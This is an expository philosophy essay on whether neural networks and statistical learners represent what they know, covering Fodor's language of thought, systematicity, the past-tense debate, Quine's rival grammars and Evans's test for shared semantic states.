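# Whether neural and statistical learners represent what they know

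## What it means for a learner to represent something

In cognitive science, a mental representation is an inner state that stands for something else, usually something outside the head. Psychologists use the idea to explain how a creature can deal with things that are not in front of it. A rat in a maze heads for food it cannot see, and the usual explanation is that something in its brain stands for the layout of the maze. Philosophers have long argued over whether the idea also fits what a learner picks up from examples. A child who hears enough English learns to speak it grammatically, though nobody has taught the child most of the rules, and an artificial neural network trained on enough text learns to complete sentences correctly. Learning changes something inside both, and the dispute is over whether that change is a representation of rules and facts, or only a cause of behaviour that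 people find convenient to describe as one.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a very small network with two possible outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". Its inputs are unfinished sentences about tourist sights, such as "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". After training, it finishes them correctly. What would make it true that this network represents where the Eiffel Tower is?

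### Inside the network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The program turns the words of a prompt into numbers and feeds them to the first layer of units. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. If a unit receives x₁, x₂ and so on, its value is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). These temporary values are the network's activations. The last layer has one unit for "Paris" and one for "Berlin", and the answer is the city whose unit has the higher activation.

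The weights start out random, so the first answers are guesses. Training presents a prompt with its right answer, measures how far off the output was, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the answers come out right, though nobody has typed in a rule about Paris or a list of sights. A system that adjusts itself to regularities in examples, instead of receiving rules, is a statistical learner. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that large language models learn in much the same way, except that they predict the next word or piece of a word in ordinary text. They also differ in scale. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, had 70 billion weights and trained on two trillion of these words and pieces.

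So a network could represent the Eiffel Tower in two places. Its weights don't change between prompts, so any lasting record of the tower's location must be in them. Any state that is about the tower at this moment must be among the activations, which last only while the network processes one prompt.

A learner's correct answers do not reveal what is in its weights or activations. Budding compares two networks with identical outputs. In the first, one mechanism handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another handles those about the Brandenburg Gate. The second has memorised its training sentences, each with a separate path. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the weights or activations, would tell the two apart. Changing the shared Eiffel Tower mechanism would change all the Eiffel Tower answers, while changing a memorised path would change only one answer.

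Memorising on this scale is possible. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned randomly assigned labels for millions of items, with no pattern to find. They also describe a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses exactly like a person by using good replies that a large team has stored for anything anyone might say to it. Most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent, solely because of how it produces its answers.

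### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

A representation's content is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical state that does the representing. On a street map, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is the layout of the streets. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that the word "vehicle" is also useful to people who have not yet decided whether a state has any content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, says that the vehicle causes the effects, while the content sets the condition under which the representation is accurate. In the Paris and Berlin network, the vehicle might be a pattern of activation across a few dozen units, and the content might be that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A researcher can measure and alter the pattern, but the content is not another part of the machine that a better instrument could detect,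 which is largely why people argue about it.

The vehicle of a representation can be hard to find in trained networks because it is often not a single unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that a vehicle could be something like a set of points in the space of possible states of a group of units.

Many things carry information without representing anything in the sense that matters here. Smoke in a forest means fire, but only in the sense that, in the circumstances, there would be no smoke without fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* stresses that this kind of meaning cannot be false, so if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The philosopher Paul Grice, who named it "natural meaning", used the example of spots that mean measles. Roche and Sober's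 *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* spells out his point that if a patient has the spots but not measles, the spots never meant measles.

A map of Toronto that puts a street on the wrong side of the railway is still a map of Toronto, but it is wrong. Beliefs can be wrong in the same way. So most philosophers require any theory of representation to allow for misrepresentation, and both Martínez and Egan list this among the basic constraints.

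A little mathematics shows why information alone cannot meet the requirement. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose half of the prompts concern sights in Paris and half concern sights in Berlin, and one unit in the network switches on for exactly the Paris prompts. The uncertainty about the unit is one bit, and knowing the city removes all of it, so the unit carries one bit of information about the city. Now suppose someone rewires the unit to switch on for exactly the Berlin prompts, while the rest of the network still treats it as a sign of Paris. Every answer is now wrong, but the unit still carries one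 bit of information about the city. The measure is also symmetrical, so the city carries as much information about the unit as the unit does about the city, yet nobody thinks the city represents the unit.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same point about people. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup that is on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where the cup is, even though the statistical link between the cup's position and the state of the visual system is as tight as before.

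If causes and correlations do not determine what an inner pattern represents, something else must, and it is hard to say what. Suppose that the only tower in a network's training sentences was the Eiffel Tower, and that the network is now given "The Television Tower is located in". That tower is in Berlin, but the network outputs "Paris" because the word "Tower" triggers the same inner pattern as before. We could say that the pattern represents the Eiffel Tower and was triggered in error. We could also say that it represents the Eiffel Tower or the Television Tower, in which case the pattern was accurate and the error came later. The causal facts are the same on both descriptions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the second description. Real networks do rely on such cues. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark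 that happened to appear on all the horse pictures in its training set.

Proposals for how a state gets its content appeal to normal conditions, biological function, or how the rest of the system uses the state. None has won general agreement.

Roche and Sober show why a creature is often better off drawing finer distinctions, even at the risk of error, than sticking to states that are never wrong. They imagine a frog whose inner state means only "fly or pellet". It never makes a mistake, but it swallows every pellet that comes past. A second frog tries to tell the two apart and sometimes fails. The second frog does better whenever the harm it avoids by refusing pellets outweighs the meals it loses by mistaking flies for pellets.

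### The engineers' use of the word

Machine learning uses "representation" much more loosely. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe it as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. In practice, researchers often require even less. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers use the term, and at the least demanding level, any state that carries information about something represents it. A network's hidden activity then represents its input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. By that standard, the Paris and Berlin network had representations before training, because its activations vary with the prompt even when its weights are random.

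This usage is fine for engineering. People who build networks need a word for inner encodings, and they can usefully ask which encodings are compact or easy to read without settling what any of them is about. But showing that a network has representations in this sense doesn't address the philosophical question. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is slowly turning into a theory on which anything causally relevant to the processing counts as a representation.

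The two senses are easy to confuse. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations converge as the models grow, because all of them are approximating one underlying reality. They called this the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Their evidence was that larger models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. Landau and Keren reply that two models can group their inputs in the same way even if nothing has determined what either model's states are about. They also cite a 2026 follow-up in which Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow, and found that much of the apparent convergence disappeared.

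### Beliefs and folk psychology

Much of the dispute concerns propositional attitudes, a family of representations that includes believing, hoping and wanting. Each is directed at something a sentence could express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo believing that the earth moves and Pia hoping that it will rain. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false.

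People routinely use these states to explain and predict one another's behavior. Someone who knows that Jay wants to avoid Sally, and that he has just heard she will be at the party, will expect him to stay at home. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and many of them regard it as a rough theory with its own laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical law, which is that someone who wants a thing and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it will tend to take that action. If folk psychology is a theory, it could turn out to be false.

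Beliefs guide action in combination with desires. Jay's belief about the party keeps him at home only because of what he wants, and with a different desire the same belief would have sent him out. The Paris and Berlin network has no desires, and it can use a location only to output the name of a city. It might still represent where the Eiffel Tower is, because a representation need not be a belief. Cognitive scientists, for instance, attribute representations to early stages of vision, and nobody holds those representations as beliefs.

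### Three questions about the same network

The question of whether the network "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is could mean any of three things. The first is whether any of the network's states has content, so that the state is about the tower and can be right or wrong about it. The second is whether the network encodes a fact or a rule, so that an identifiable structure, rather than a collection of separate associations, underlies all its answers about the tower. The third is whether what the network has amounts to belief or knowledge.

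The answers can differ. A pattern of activation might stand for the Eiffel Tower even though the network had memorised the step from there to "Paris" separately for each phrasing. The pattern would then have content, but the network would not have encoded the tower's location as a single fact. A single structure could also lie behind a family of answers without having any meaning of its own. Budding allows for this when adapting the philosopher Martin Davies's conditions for knowing a rule that one has nowhere written down.

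Belief and knowledge require more than representation. Yetman argues that language models process representations, but takes no position on whether they believe or know anything. On most philosophical accounts, knowledge requires more than a true representation. Baker and colleagues mention justification as one candidate for the additional requirement, and Budding notes that knowing the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is. Finding a representation of the Eiffel Tower in a network's activations therefore does not by itself show that the network has a belief about it.

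### The positions

Realism about representation is the view that inner states have content regardless of anyone's purposes in describing them. A realist holds that there is a correct answer, even if no one has found it, to whether the pattern in the network stands for the Eiffel Tower or for either of two towers.

According to the computational theory of mind, thinking is computation. In the theory's classical form, the mind carries out rule-governed operations on inner symbols that have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* treats representation as one of the theory's basic concepts.

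Eliminativism about belief is the view that there are no beliefs, desires or other propositional attitudes. On this view, folk psychology is a false theory, and people will abandon the idea of belief just as they abandoned the idea that demons cause madness. Paul Churchland, its best-known defender, rejects beliefs but not representation as such.

Eliminativists about representation go further and deny that any inner states have content. They expect to explain intelligent behaviour by inner causes and a creature's interactions with its surroundings, without saying that any of those causes is about anything.

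Deflationists such as Egan accept that the inner states and their computations are real, but hold that giving them content is a useful way to describe them, not a report of a special relation to the world. A deflationist can agree with a realist about every weight and activation in the Paris and Berlin network. On the deflationist's view, researchers label one of the patterns "Eiffel Tower" because doing so makes the network's success easier to explain.

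## The computational theory of mind and the claim that learning needs representation

Jerry Fodor gave the classical computational theory of mind its best-known form. He held that people think in an inner language, usually called Mentalese or the language of thought, which has words and a grammar but is not spoken by anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of a Mentalese word for whales and another for mammals, which combine into a sentence meaning that whales are mammals. On this view, a person who believes that whales are mammals stands in a certain psychological relation to that sentence.

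Hoping and wanting are different relations to the same kind of sentence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general statement of the view, a person has an attitude A towards a proposition P if and only if the person bears the relation specific to A to a mental representation that means P. Someone who believes that it will rain and someone who hopes so therefore have the same inner sentence, but their minds use it differently.

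Fodor (1980) argued for inner sentences by claiming that to think that Marvin is melancholy is to represent him as melancholy, and not as morose or moody. He reasoned that nobody can do this without being related to a representation with exactly that content. This second step needs more support. A person can walk with a limp without being related to an inner object called a limp, and perhaps a person can represent Marvin as melancholy without having a separate inner item that does the representing.

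Not every belief can have its own stored sentence, because people believe far too many things, most of which they have never considered. Fodor answered that only the core cases, the thoughts that take part in mental processes, are explicit, and the rest are dispositions. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that nobody has explained how a disposition could come to play a part in reasoning, so the classical theory has no account of most of what people believe.

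### How form can do the work of meaning

The theory's great attraction is that it explains how a physical process could be a sensible train of thought. Imagine a machine with a tape, and two habits. Whenever a string of the form X & Y is on the tape, the machine writes X. Whenever both X and X → Y are on the tape, it writes Y. Now let P mean that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, R that the Brandenburg Gate is in Berlin, and F that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and start the machine with two strings:

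1. P & R
2. P → F
3. P (from line 1)
4. F (from lines 2 and 3)

The machine has responded only to shapes, and it would have done the same if P had meant that snow is white. Yet if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 4 must be true as well. A string X & Y is true only when both its parts are true, so if it is true, X must be true. A string X → Y is false when X is true and Y is false, so if it is true and X is true, Y must be true too. The machine's designer can check this once for all strings of these shapes, and the machine can then preserve truth by responding to shape alone. The derivation doesn't explain why P is about the Eiffel Tower, so Fodor needed a separate theory of content.

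*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, states two conditions that make a system classical. First, complex representations must have simpler representations as parts, and the meaning of the whole must depend on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, the processes that transform the representations must respond to that structure. Both conditions concern physical states, so in a brain, some physical relation must correspond to the relation "is a part of".

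They contrast the tape machine with a small network in which a node labelled "A & B" excites another labelled "A". This network also gets from A & B to A, but no part of the first node means A. The ampersand is only in the label, which is there for the reader. Swapping all the labels would not change how the network runs, whereas changing the strings on the tape would change how the tape machine behaves.

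The machine's two rules are not written anywhere on its tape. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this and think it unavoidable, for a reason that goes back to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Suppose the machine could write F only after consulting a stored statement of its second rule, "If X and X → Y are on the tape, write Y." It would have to detect that the condition holds in the present case and then do what the statement prescribes. But that is another step from "if this, then that" and "this" to "that", the kind of step the stored statement was supposed to make possible. Another stored statement would be needed to license it, and so on without end. At some point the machine has to be built to take the step without consulting a stored statement.

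So a classical machine can have all its rules in its wiring, but it must represent the material that the rules transform. A classical program that works out the grammar of sentences must represent the structure of the sentence it is analysing, but it need not contain a statement of the grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that many of their opponents have misread the theory on this point. Because they concede that rules can be wired in, a person's regular behaviour is poor evidence, even for a classicist, that the person represents a rule. Fodor's argument about learning supports inner representations more directly.

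### The argument from learning

Reduced to its steps, the argument of Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought* runs as follows.

1. To learn a concept or a rule is to form hypotheses and test them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if the learner represents it.
3. So before learning anything, a learner must already have a medium in which to represent hypotheses.

The kind of learning Fodor had in mind is familiar from psychology experiments. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes an experiment in which people see objects of various shapes, sizes and colours, hear which of them are "daxes", and have to work out that a dax is anything small or red. Somebody who solves this has presumably considered a few wrong answers before the right one, which they could not have considered without the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. Fodor applied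 the same reasoning to a child's first language and concluded, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, that a child can learn a spoken language only by already having an inner one.

There is something right about this, and *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post in his defence, says what it is: there is no induction without a space of hypotheses. The standard rule for learning from evidence is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after data d as

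P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / Σ P(d|h′)P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration. The data can raise or lower the probability of anything on the list. They cannot add to the list, and a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero keeps it.

Fodor also drew a much more startling conclusion, that most of the concepts ordinary words express are unlearned. A learner might put a concept together from simpler ones, but a primitive concept has no simpler concepts as parts, so a hypothesis about what it applies to would have to contain the concept itself. In 1981 he argued that most of the concepts ordinary words express must be primitive, because attempts to define the words in simpler terms had nearly always failed. His notorious example was CARBURETOR. He added, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he was bolder and held that nobody can learn even complex concepts,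 because anyone who can entertain the hypothesis that daxes are small or red things already has the concept SMALL OR RED.

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, accepts that learners test hypotheses and must think them first, but denies that thinking something once shows that one was able to think it. If Cindy draws a ball at random from a bag of 10,000 and happens to get number 58, it does not follow that she had the ability to draw number 58. Many psychologists suppose that minds come up with hypotheses by random sampling. If they are right, a learner might hit on a thought containing a new concept by luck, find that it fits the evidence, and only then be able to think it at will. This reply helps only learners that rely on chance in this way.

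Gradient training, the usual way of training neural networks, poses a problem for the second premise. Take a single weight w, an input x and a target t, so that the unit's output is wx and the error is ½(t − wx)². Training replaces w with

w + η(t − wx)x

where η is a number that sets the size of the steps. With x and t both equal to 1, η at 0.5 and a starting weight of 0.2, the weight goes to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. It is heading for 1, which is the right value, but nothing in the system states that 1 is the right value, and the system does not hold 0.9 and 1 side by side to see which fits the data better. A large network does the same thing with billions of weights at once.

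Rule and Piantadosi, setting out the case for Fodor, reply that the argument still applies because a network's design fixes which settings of the weights are possible. Each setting amounts to a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs, and training only moves the network from one to another. This description is correct, but it changes the meaning of "hypothesis". A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl does not represent the places where it might have stopped. If the second premise means that the learner has an inner state whose content is the hypothesis, gradient training is a counterexample. If it means only that the learner must be capable of ending up in the right state, it is true of everything that learns, and it implies only that a learner's make-up limits what it can learn, which nobody disputes. The psychologist Susan Carey, whom Rule and Piantadosi quote, calls the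 corresponding notion of possessing a concept "unproblematic, but empty".

Fodor did not count it as learning if somebody acquired a concept from a pill or a bump on the head, because the evidence does not then support what the person ends up with. Each weight change depends on the error in the last answer, so a defender of Fodor who says that weight adjustment is not really learning cannot rely on that reason. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, also reject the demand that learning be hypothesis testing, and count memorising and association as ways to learn a concept. These points remove one reason for thinking that representations had to be in a network from the start, but they are not evidence against representations in a network that has finished training.

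### Are most concepts innate?

Rule and Piantadosi dispute Fodor's conclusion about innateness, though they agree with him that learning can't extend what a mind could express in principle. In their view, human minds can already express any computation, as people show when they master programming languages that have this power. But actual minds have limited memory. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't directly form a concept that takes six. If it groups three of the symbols under one new name and the other three under another, it can form the concept by combining the two names. Psychologists call this chunking, and it makes a concept available that was not available before.

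They also deny that a concept must lack parts if it contains no simpler concepts. A letter in a computer file consists of bits, none of which is a letter. CARBURETOR might likewise consist of simple computations that are not themselves concepts. If so, the failure to define it in other words shows very little.

Finally, they propose to measure how far a mind possesses a concept instead of asking whether it does. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the amount that the learner still has to get from its surroundings. The degree of possession is then

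T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with *The Hobbit*, which they estimate takes about 587,000 bits to specify. A plain word processor has to get practically all of those bits from the typist, so it hardly possesses the book. A second program adds nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user only has to press them in the right order, which takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits, so this program possesses nearly all of the book, even though both programs can produce exactly the same texts. By the same measure, someone who has never heard of carburettors possesses almost nothing of the concept CARBURETOR, and a class on car repair supplies most of the rest.

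The point about hidden parts undermines Fodor's 1981 argument, which depended on most concepts being primitive. Rule and Piantadosi admit that it does not undermine his 2008 argument, since he had by then dropped that assumption. The point about chunking is one Fodor had partly conceded in 1975, when he accepted that memory limits can put concepts out of reach. He set those limits aside because he was considering a mind with unlimited resources, which is a poor model for studying what happens to children. A follower of Fodor has a better objection to the measure, which treats a concept as a computation. Fodor thought that a concept gets its content from its causal links to things in the world, and a count of bits leaves those out.

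### Systematic thought and the dilemma for networks

If gradient training is learning, we still don't know whether it could produce a mind like ours. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that it could not, or at least not in a way that would undermine the classical theory. They were arguing against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, which was then regaining popularity.

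People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this the systematicity of thought. They contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where someone could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language that way. In the classical theory, the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different arrangement, which explains why anyone who can form one can form the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that the same holds for animals, so that a creature that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

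A network of labelled nodes can have a node for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John". Spreading each representation over many units does not help, since those units need not mean anything individually. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of network parts, they have shown how a brain might run Fodor's theory but have not offered an alternative to it.

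Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that the dilemma rests on a false picture of connectionism, because its practitioners had often tried to give networks structured representations. One attempt was due to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Simply adding up the activation patterns for "John", "loves" and "girl" will not do, since the sum is the same whoever loves whom. Millière and Buckner make this point about averaging word vectors, which treats "a law book" and "a book law" as identical. Smolensky instead multiplied each word's pattern by a pattern for its role before adding:

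John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ beloved

Here ⊗ multiplies every number in one pattern by every number in the other, which gives a table of products. Swapping the roles gives a different total, and if the role patterns are suitably chosen, multiplying the total by the pattern for "lover" gives back "John". The total therefore has structure that a network can use. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that only the total is physically present in the network. They argued that "John" can be calculated from the total but is not present as a part of it, and so cannot cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reviewed the models proposed by then, including Smolensky's, and found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

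Another reply is that classicists are not much better off. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a system of symbols can have a grammar that allows "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John." To explain systematicity, classicists have to add the assumption that human minds have the right sort of grammar, and it seems fair to let connectionists add a comparable assumption about training. A good part of the argument then becomes an empirical question about which networks become systematic and after what training.

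Early results supported Fodor. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks saw "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs, and were then tested on commands like "jump twice". They got at most about 1 per cent of these right, much as a student of the phrase book would. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages to give it practice in combining new words after a few examples. It did about as well as people on a test of that skill and made almost no errors with "jump", but it still failed completely when the answers had to be longer than those in its training.

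Redhardt, Akram and Schug, in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), found that standard networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts without special training of this sort, provided that the networks and their training sets are large enough and the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations. In the networks that succeeded, the separate parts of a task could also be recovered from the activations with a linear probe, a simple model trained to pick out a feature. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected something like this, since they thought that systematic behaviour needs representations with parts. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network's processing responds to it, which was their second condition.

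Adequate coverage can require a great many examples. In *The Coverage Principle*, also from 2025, Chang and colleagues gave transformers, the type of network behind large language models, tasks that involve combining two facts, such as working out who employs Ann's mother. The number of examples required grew at least as fast as the square of the number of items, and a network twenty times larger needed just as many. Training on written-out intermediate steps reduced the number. A child learning a new verb needs far fewer sentences. Together, the two studies are evidence against the claim that ordinary networks can't be systematic, but they support the suspicion that nothing in the networks' design guarantees it.

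### The past tense of English verbs

An earlier version of this argument concerned the English past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", and later go back to "went". The traditional explanation is that they first memorise individual forms, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that went through similar stages with no stored rule.

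Their network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with no units in between. Each unit stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds, and a verb switched on the units that matched its sounds. Training started with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for another 190 rounds. Just after the change, the network did worse on irregular verbs that it had previously got right, and tended to produce forms like "goed", but it later recovered. They also tested it on 86 rarer verbs that were not in its training set, and it got over 90 per cent of the output features right for the regular ones.

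Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, a psychologist and a linguist, replied in 1988 with a long and damaging critique. The network could get most of a word's features right and still get the word wrong, and for about a third of the new regular verbs it gave a wrong form or none at all. It gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because its only input was the sound of the verb, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, although English speakers say "rang" and "wrung". It could also have learned to form a tense by reversing the word, which no human language does. Pinker and Prince traced the dip in the learning curve to a sudden, large increase in regular verbs in the training set, and they found no such increase in records of children's speech.

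Even a perfect past-tense network would have refuted only the claim that children consult an explicit rule, one stored as an item that they retrieve, and not the classical theory as a whole. Rumelhart had said that a single process should account for both regular and exceptional forms, and thought classicists would deny this. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that everybody believes the same neurons produce "walked" and "went". They also repeated that a classical machine may have its rules in its wiring. But they allowed that finding explicit rules in learners would be very embarrassing for connectionists.

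Later networks removed many of the faults. In 1993 Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained a network with a layer of hidden units on an artificial vocabulary that grew gradually from 20 verbs to 500. It occasionally made errors like "goed", even though its training vocabulary never changed suddenly. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a more modern design that takes in a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense in the same way, so it does not need the awkward coding by threes. It was right on nearly 99 per cent of regular verbs that it had not seen in training. It did badly on unseen irregular verbs, but people also cannot work out that the past tense of "go" is "went" without having heard it.

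A model can give the right answers without arriving at them as people do. A standard test is to ask for the past tense of an invented verb such as "spling", for which some people prefer "splinged" and others "splang" or "splung". In 2019, Maria Corkery and colleagues ran Kirov and Cotterell's network many times from different random starting weights and found that its agreement with human preferences varied widely between runs. When they averaged the runs, treating each as one participant, the network matched people less well than an older model based on explicit rules.

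## Rules that are stored, rules that are built in and rules that only fit

A child who says "walked" and a network that outputs "walked" both fit the rule "add -ed". This is weak evidence about how either one produces the word, because behaviour that fits one set of rules always fits others too. Quine (1970) gave the best-known version of this problem in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagined two grammars of English, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and the other streamlined and modern, that count exactly the same sentences as grammatical. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

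In Quine's terms, both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. But each grammar guides only half of them, since he holds that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the behaviour of native speakers but guide none of them. Falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies in the same way, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist who rounds a corner in accordance with complicated equations she has never seen.

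The linguist Noam Chomsky took a position in between, holding that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. A rival grammar could therefore allow exactly the same sentences and still be wrong. Quine asked what evidence could favour one over the other. Suppose a sentence has the form ABC, and one grammar builds it from AB and C while the other builds it from A and BC. Asking native speakers whether AB is a real part of the sentence won't settle it, because the question has no clear meaning without a test for being a real part. Quine allowed that such a test might exist, but insisted that the difference show up in what speakers are disposed to do beyond accepting the same sentences. He suggested that they might accept some transformations or inferences and not others. Most philosophers think Chomsky dealt with this adequately, though King argues in *Quine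 and Chomsky* that he did not.

Some cases of competing rules are much easier to settle than Quine's. Budding describes a network that tells cats from dogs and might be using either the ears (pointed or floppy) or the pupils (slitted or round). Both rules fit all its answers so far, but they would give different answers for a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils. Quine's two grammars agree about every possible sentence, so no new sentence could distinguish them.

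### Built in without being stored

In 1982, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways a system can represent something, allowing for a case between storing a rule and merely fitting it. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains and defends the distinction. An explicit representation is a physical item that the system stores, interprets and uses. A calculator that looked up 2 + 2 in a table of sums would explicitly represent those sums. An implicit representation is anything that follows logically from the explicit ones. If a system explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears, it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

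Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but no rule of arithmetic is written inside it. Engineers designed its circuits to produce the right answers. The rules that Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed a classical machine to have in its wiring are tacit in the same sense.

Spitzer argues that a circuit like that represents how to add. The argument uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. The circuits carry information about how to add, and engineers put them there for that purpose. Spitzer extends the argument to crickets. A female cricket finds a male by his song with the help of a tube in her body that transmits songs of the right frequency. The philosopher Andy Clark had cited her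 as a creature that manages without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that her body tacitly represents how to find a mate, because natural selection gave it that function.

The cricket example shows how little is needed to count as tacit representation under Spitzer's argument. Spitzer uses "information" in an everyday sense, in which anyone who can do a flip turn in a swimming pool has information about how to do one. In that sense, every organ that does its job well has information about how to do it, so a heart would tacitly represent how to pump blood. The category of tacit representation also does not help with Quine's problem. One calculator might add in binary and another digit by digit in decimal, and engineers could have built both to conform to the rules of arithmetic. Saying that both tacitly represent arithmetic leaves out this difference in method,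 which is the sort of difference Chomsky claimed to find between grammars.

### A hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans found a way to test that difference. He described a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines a name with a predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If a names John and F means "is bald", the sentence made of F and a means that John is bald.

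A theorist could describe a speaker's knowledge of this language in two ways. One theory has 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence, and the other has only 21. Ten of the 21 each specify what one name stands for, ten each specify what one predicate is true of, and the last states that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so behaviour that fits one also fits the other.

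Evans thought that the shorter theory could be the right one if it matched the causes of the speaker's behaviour, even though he did not think that speakers believe its twenty-one statements in the way they believe that it is raining. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) quotes his condition that the speaker must have twenty inner states, one for each name and predicate. Two of these states must help explain the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each state must help explain the reactions to the ten sentences that contain its word. The list of 100 would better describe someone with a separate state for each sentence.

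Evans pointed to learning and loss as evidence that could distinguish these speakers. Suppose that a learner hears, and comes to understand, only the nineteen sentences that contain a or F (ten contain a, ten contain F and one contains both). Together these sentences include every word of the language. Without further teaching, someone with shared states could go on to understand the remaining 81 sentences, but someone with separate states could not. The same reasoning applies to repairing a loss and to changing what a word means.

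| What happens | Speaker with 100 separate states | Speaker with 20 shared states |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the 19 sentences containing a or F | Understands 19 | Can understand all 100 |
| Loses one state through damage | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 |
| Relearns one of several lost sentences with a in them | Regains that sentence | Regains the others too |
| Learns from one sentence that a now names Harry | Changes 1 sentence | Changes 10 |

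No single row is decisive. For example, one injury could destroy ten separate states that lie side by side in the brain, and the speaker would seem to have lost a single shared state. Relearning would show the difference, because reteaching one of the ten sentences would not bring back the other nine. If the evidence from learning, loss and relearning all supported twenty states, it would be very hard to maintain that the speaker had a hundred.

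This largely answers Quine. The two theories agree about every sentence but predict different behaviour from speakers after certain kinds of teaching or injury. Those predictions provide the link to observable dispositions that he asked for. They differ because only one of the theories describes shared parts. Distinguishing two grammars that both have shared parts, but divide the work differently among those parts, would require subtler evidence of the same kind.

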